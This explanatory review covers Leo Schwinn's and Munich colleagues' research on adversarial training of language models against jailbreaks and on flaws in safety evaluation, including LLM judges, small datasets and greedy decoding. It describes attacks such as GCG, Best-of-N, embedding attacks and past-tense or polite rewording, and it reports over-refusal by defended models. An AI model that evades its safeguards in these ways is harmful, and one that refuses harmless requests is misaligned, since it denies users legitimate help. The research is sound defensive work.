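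The embedding changes themselves caused the gains. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the C-AdvIPO training without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between Gemma models' losses under embedding-space attacks and under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of four models, so the evidence is weaker than the correlation suggests. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) have since worked on a theoretical explanation of why training on embeddings helps against attacks in text.

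R2D2's full training took about 166 million passes through the model, against 553,000 for C-AdvIPO and 234,000 for C-AdvUL, which is the basis for the claim of at least 299 times less compute. Most of the difference comes from attacks that need less compute, and the rest from training on fewer examples. Updating the weights on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2. Training with even a one-step attack cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, though with a somewhat larger loss of usefulness.

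The size of that loss depends heavily on how it is measured. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no model lost more than four points. The losses on MT-Bench were larger, and Zephyr's score fell by almost a quarter. Xhonneux and colleagues traced part of this gap to a flaw in common practice. Researchers usually test safety with the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, but test knowledge without it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in a chat and still score well on knowledge tests.

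The Zephyr model trained with R2D2, for example, answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, which Xhonneux and colleagues had phrased as blunt commands like those in the training data. It would refuse "Tell me a story" but comply when asked politely. Their own Zephyr model answered 99% of the requests. The gap was smaller on 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, of which the R2D2 model refused 308 and theirs refused 217.

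They also checked for obfuscated gradients by removing the budget from the embedding-space attack, which then broke every model, as it should when gradients are not obfuscated. The defence makes jailbreaks written in text harder, but it does not stop someone who has the weights and can change the embeddings freely, so the problem that Schwinn and colleagues had raised for open models in 2023 remained.

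### Natural requests outside the training data

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *MixAT* that the training misses some weaknesses that attacks in text exploit, and they combined both kinds of attack in their own method. In February 2026 a team at TUM that included Günnemann and Schwinn located the problem elsewhere. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) noted that adversarially trained models could resist an elaborate attack and then comply with the same request in another language or in the past tense.

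They distinguished two sources of error. Training may fail to find the worst change to a given request, and the requests in the training data may cover too little of what people could naturally write. Researchers had concentrated on finding worse changes, but past a certain point this can't help with requests far from the training data.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), first broadens the training data. Ordinary language models predict an answer from a prompt, but a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can also propose prompts that would plausibly lead to a given answer. Hu and colleagues used one to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in their training set and kept the 16 most effective for each, 1,600 in all. They then ran C-AdvUL's embedding-based training on these prompts, but removed the cut-offs and the limit on how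 far embeddings could move, and replaced the loss on ordinary conversations with a penalty for departing from the original model's answers. They made the same three changes when training the C-AdvUL models they used for comparison.

A short proof supports the approach. Suppose the loss under attack never exceeds M in size, and τ is the average total variation distance between the generated prompts and the real ones, meaning the largest difference in the probability the two assign to any set of prompts. Then

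| R_true − R_generated | ≤ 2Mτ

where R_true is the average loss under attack on real prompts and R_generated is the same average on generated ones. Better generated prompts thus bring the training goal closer to the real one. Nobody can measure τ, however, because nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, so the bound gives no figure for the robustness of an actual model.

Hu and colleagues ran five attacks on 100 harmful behaviours and counted a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeded. They measured usefulness with XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. All results are percentages.

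| Training | Llama3-8B: behaviours broken | Llama3-8B: harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-14B: behaviours broken | Qwen2.5-14B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100 | 66.0 | 100 | 74.8 |
| C-AdvUL, with the changes above | 88 | 46.4 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 77 | 45.6 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 18 | 46.4 |

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the attack that most resembles DAT's training data, which also generates its prompts with a diffusion language model. On Llama3-8B, this attack succeeded on 88% of the behaviours with C-AdvUL and 32% with DAT. The other four attacks had success rates between 0 and 13% with C-AdvUL, and DAT did about as well against them. None of the five attacks used translation or the past tense, the failures that had motivated the work, so whether DAT fixes them is an open question.

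Further experiments support this explanation. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from one to 16 cut the success rate of the diffusion-based attack from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded on 61% of behaviours, so the quantity of data alone does not explain the improvement. The method also needs the changes to embeddings. When the model was trained on the generated prompts without them, an attack that tries many random variations of a request succeeded 88% of the time.

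DAT's main drawback is still that it refuses harmless requests. Both DAT models refused more than half of the harmless XSTest requests, and on Qwen2.5-14B DAT did worse than C-AdvUL. Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and refusals. At settings where Llama3-8B answered almost as many harmless requests as the original model, DAT was still about as robust to the diffusion-based attack as earlier methods, but it lost much of its advantage.

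### How far the research shifted

The list of 26 publications in ML Anthology's *Schwinn, Leo* gives a rough measure of the turn to language models:

| Year | Publications listed | On language model safety, robustness or unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 | 11 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | 2 | 2 |

The list is incomplete because it leaves out preprints such as the one on DAT, and it counts a workshop paper and its later conference version separately. The database csauthors.net lists at least 55 papers by Schwinn from 2020 to 2025, including preprints. Language models added to Schwinn's earlier interests more than they replaced them, and eight of the eleven publications from 2025 were about something else. The change is clearer in Schwinn's first-author papers. All four from 2021 and 2022 deal with images or human vision, while the two since then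 deal with attacks on language models.

Much of the other work was also about robustness. The study of certified defences that Schwinn had begun with Gidel and Dobre appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, and that year he and colleagues in Munich published a way to test image classifiers with adversarial images from a generative model. Two papers from 2025 deal with choosing which images people should label when some of the data are unlike anything in the training set, a problem close to the outlier detection he had worked on during his doctorate. His work on graphs with Günnemann's group covered attacks against graph transformers, which apply the architecture behind language models to networks of connected items, and the generation of artificial relational databases. His time-series papers cover forecasting and a way to speed up models by merging similar pieces of their input.

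## Work on how language model safety is measured, 2025 and 2026

Xhonneux and colleagues had tested their defence on 40 harmful requests, and other researchers used similarly small sets. From late 2024 to 2026, Schwinn and several co-authors examined how much such tests can show. They wrote two position papers, which argue for a view rather than present a new method. They also measured two of the problems with such tests in separate studies, one before the position papers and one after.

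Simon Geisler, Tim Beyer and Yan Scholten, who did much of this work with Schwinn, all listed TUM's computer science department and the Munich Data Science Institute as their affiliations and publish with Günnemann. Geisler develops attacks on language models, and in 2024 Geisler and Schwinn showed that simple changes to an attack could break a seemingly robust defence. Beyer led the second position paper and the group's testing software. Scholten led the research on sampling many answers from a model. ML Anthology lists two more papers from the group at ICLR 2026, one on unlearning, with Scholten, and one on attacks that take sampling into account, with Beyer and Scholten.

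### The argument from image classifiers

Schwinn published the first position paper in February 2025 with colleagues including Scholten and Stephen Casper, whose earlier work included adversarial training on a model's internal representations. They start from the defences for image models that were later shown not to work, and argue that the same mistakes are easier to make and harder to correct with language models.

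They define the worst an attacker can do to a model f on an input x as

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and d measures how far the output moves. A successful attack gives a lower bound on δ*, and a certified defence gives an upper bound. For an image classifier, C(x) contains every image within ε of the original, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. Language models have no agreed definition of C(x) or d, because attackers may write whatever they like, people disagree about what is harmful, and an answer can comply with a harmful request and still be wrong or useless.

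The usual tests also don't separate whether a developer chose the right behaviour for a model from whether the model keeps to that behaviour under attack. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. If the developer never trained the model to avoid this, the model scores badly even when nobody is attacking it.

A further premise is that automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence, and that people who write jailbreaks by hand do better. On images, by contrast, a white-box attack breaks practically any undefended network, so its failure against a defended one is informative. The unreliability of automated attacks on language models also rules out one of the checks that Athalye and colleagues had recommended, that an attack without limits should always succeed.

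Finally, Schwinn and colleagues doubt that other researchers will catch the errors. Independent teams broke more than 50 defences published in the earlier research, but repeating this for language models would take far more computing power and manual work. Many studies also test commercial models that companies can change at any time. When an attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter.

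They mainly recommend splitting the problem into measurable parts. One test could be whether an attack gets a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another could use a model trained to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. A successful input would then be known to exist, and recognising success would not require a judge. They also want separate benchmarks for separate harms, public leaderboards, more work on open models (even fairly small ones), and research access to fixed versions of commercial models. They think universities contribute more through reliable findings than by breaking the newest product.

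The paper also discusses objections to this programme. The main one is that simple tests may miss real misuse, because real attackers face a whole system with filters and monitoring, and may exploit parts of it outside the model. People, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a request in the past tense or asking politely could get past safety training. Another objection is that progress in AI may soon make results on small models obsolete. A third is that the paper dwells on the difficulties of language and neglects its advantages for defenders, who have had success with filters that read requests and answers.

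Schwinn and colleagues reply that simple tests should complement realistic ones. That answer suits research on better attacks, where a clear target matters most, but it helps less in deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a model that never reveals its key might still answer a reworded harmful request. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences, independently identified similar problems with two co-authors at about the same time. Schwinn and colleagues promised to review their arguments after a year or more and invited critics to take part.

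### Noise from the data to the verdict

Beyer and colleagues published the second position paper in March 2025 and a revised version at ICML 2026. They look for errors at each stage of a safety test, from the choice of requests to the final verdict.

The first problem is that the datasets are small. Most contain 100 to 500 harmful requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many studies use only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues cite one that four of them had co-written, the paper by Xhonneux and colleagues, which used 40 requests. With 20 successes out of 40, the interval widens to about 34% to 66%. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting this uncertainty and using the full dataset for headline claims, with a small fixed subset for trying out ideas. New requests, released perhaps every quarter,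 would show whether a defence works only on the old ones.

Small technical choices also affect the results. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable combinations of chat template, numerical precision and token filter. Its success rate varied from 71% to 85%, and was 47% without a system message. Studies also give different attacks different amounts of computing power. Beyer and colleagues want researchers to hold either the effort or the success rate constant when comparing attacks.

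Most studies generate the model's answers with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, although chatbots normally choose among likely tokens at random. In the last stage, an LLM judge rates the answers. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges rate 5.27 million answers, and the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They advise using more than one judge, checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence, and always reporting how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.

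*AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a software toolbox by Beyer, Schwinn, Günnemann and colleagues that helps make experiments reproducible. It brings together published attacks, datasets and 13 judges, records the settings of every run, and warns users when a judge's set-up differs from the published one. Correcting errors in how earlier software handled tokens raised measured attack success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, data and attack. The toolbox works mainly with open models, and results can still vary slightly between computers. Beyer and colleagues say researchers often write their own code because shared toolboxes are inflexible and poorly maintained, a problem that *AdversariaLLM* also has to overcome.

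Beyer and colleagues also give arguments for keeping current practices. Small datasets make research faster and affordable for universities, and one team needed only 50 requests to show that attacks tailored to each model nearly always succeed. Image generation advanced rapidly despite a much-criticised quality measure. LLM judges may be the only practical option, and if models learn to deceive their testers, studying their internal workings may matter more than improving the judges. Small datasets are enough when the effect is large, as when an attack breaks a defence completely, but not for ranking two defences a few percentage points apart, which many papers try to do.

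The first paper recommends narrow, simple test datasets, while the second recommends larger, more varied ones that resemble real conversations. Researchers could use simple datasets to develop attacks and realistic ones to support claims about safety, but a university group with little computing power would often have to choose between them.

### What a single answer can hide

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) studied the problem of greedy decoding before the position papers appeared, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. Greedy decoding yields one answer per question, so a model can pass an unlearning test even if some of its other likely answers contain the information it was supposed to forget. The paper was an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, according to Schwinn.

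Suppose a model leaks a password in 1% of its answers to a certain question. The greedy answer may well be clean. But if users ask 100 times and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The reverse calculation shows how little a clean record proves. If 100 sampled answers contain no leak, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

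Bringing this bound below 1% takes 299 clean answers.

The second formula is a special case of the paper's first measure. If S of n sampled answers leak, the bound is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S, and it holds with probability at least 1 − α. One leak in 100 answers raises the 95% bound from 3% to about 4.7%.

The second measure covers partial leaks, for which each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − α, the chance that the next answer scores above x is no more than

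(share of sampled answers scoring above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, the added margin is about 12 percentage points for 100 answers and 4 points for 1,024. This bound is looser than the first because it holds for every threshold x at once. Two other measures put upper bounds on the average leak and its standard deviation. For everyday development, Scholten and colleagues suggest a simpler score without a guarantee, the sample mean plus twice the standard deviation. This score penalises a model that usually leaks little but occasionally leaks a lot.

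They tried the first measure on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampled answers still contained it, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The actual rates may be lower, but the correct sampled answers are enough to show that the greedy test was misleading. On a benchmark about invented authors, they sampled 1,024 answers to one question and found that unlearning methods with identical greedy scores could leak very different amounts of information.

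Scholten and colleagues found the same with safety training. When they tested three models on 100 harmful requests, the models consistently looked safer under greedy decoding than under sampling.

They also proposed a remedy that adds two terms to the unlearning loss. One lowers the entropy (the variety) of answers about the forgotten material, and a smaller opposing term preserves variety elsewhere. When the model is very confident in an answer, they also switch it to greedy decoding. With a strong enough penalty, nearly all the variety on forgotten topics disappeared, with little effect on the model's general usefulness. This makes a leak through repeated sampling less likely, but it doesn't prove that the information is gone from the weights. The guarantees also apply only to the exact questions tested, not to versions rewritten by an attacker.

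### Checking the judges by hand

Scholten and colleagues assumed a perfect way to recognise a leak. To recognise harmful answers, researchers rely on LLM judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint by Schwinn, Moritz Ladenburger, Beyer and others, compares these judges with people.

The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and ran five common attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. An answer counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. The team labelled 2,370 answers itself and hired labellers through the company Labelbox for the rest. A check of 90 of the hired labellers' verdicts found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

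Human raters saw only answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attacks end in refusals, which would have used up the labelling budget. By the paper's counts, they rated 1,437 of these answers harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also reports that each higher rating on the 1-to-5 scale was rarer, which fits only the counts. Nearly four in five of the labelled answers were therefore false alarms, even under a fairly broad definition of harm.

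The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer above a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

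These errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags even one answer. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 refusals. The team corrected each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. GCG-REINFORCE, which Geisler and others in Munich had developed, uses a judge's verdicts to improve its attempts, so it could also exploit the judge's errors. Across several attacks, later attempts were not consistently more harmful than earlier ones.

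The "coin flip" claim describes how judges perform on answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They would be more accurate on the full mix of answers, which includes obvious refusals. Flagged answers are still the right group to examine for attack success rates, because they are the ones researchers count. But nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the correction removes false alarms without adding back any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, and the corrected rates may be too low.

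The team released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges did best, which raises their average accuracy from 57% to 70% (the paper also gives the starting figure as 53%). The team chose these requests using the same labels it used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new answers. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing future judges, contains 971 answers on which no more than one judge was right. Answers that are hard for some judges seem to be hard for others too. Some judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on answers that all the others had got wrong.

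### Other studies of judges

Two independent studies from later in 2026 reached different results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods with human labels on two existing collections of 400 and 330 answers. The best method, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first collection and 95.2% of the second. The HarmBench judge, which did little better than chance in the Munich study, matched them on 88.3% of the first.

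Easy refusals explain only part of the difference, because the second collection contained none. But only 73 of its 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every answer unsuccessful would have scored 78%. One method with 85.5% accuracy was wrong about more than a third of the answers it called successful. The answers also came from different models, and neither collection was limited to answers a judge had flagged. Mu's results suggest that good judges can work well on a typical mix of answers, but they don't rule out frequent errors among the answers that determine an attack's reported success.

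Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found errors in the opposite direction. Eight language models judged the same 900 answers under the same instructions, and the share they labelled as compliance with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. The errors came from small models, which often labelled harmful answers as evasive when the answers were presented as fiction or history. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of another 900 answers as compliance, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time because most answers were refusals. In a small sample labelled by people, estimated compliance was 27.1%, compared with the reference judge's 16.5% on the same answers.

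A judge can thus make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is, and a correction made for one judge and one set of answers may not work for another. This supports Beyer and colleagues' advice to check a sample by hand in every new study.

### Funding and public views

In the acknowledgements of *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (November 2025), Schwinn thanks Coefficient Giving for funding. Coefficient Giving is a US philanthropy that also supports research on language model safety at the University of Oxford, according to the university's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*.

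Schwinn's known public views concern research practice. In the announcement of his April 2025 talk for Munich NLP, he repeats the 2023 workshop paper's warning that faulty tests create a false sense of security. He is also the main organiser of the BlogPost Track at ICLR. In the February 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues say they are not taking a political stance on the risks of language models or criticising the role of industry. They add that technical means alone seem unlikely to solve the robustness problem completely, and that people need to know the models' limits so that nobody deploys them irresponsibly in critical applications.
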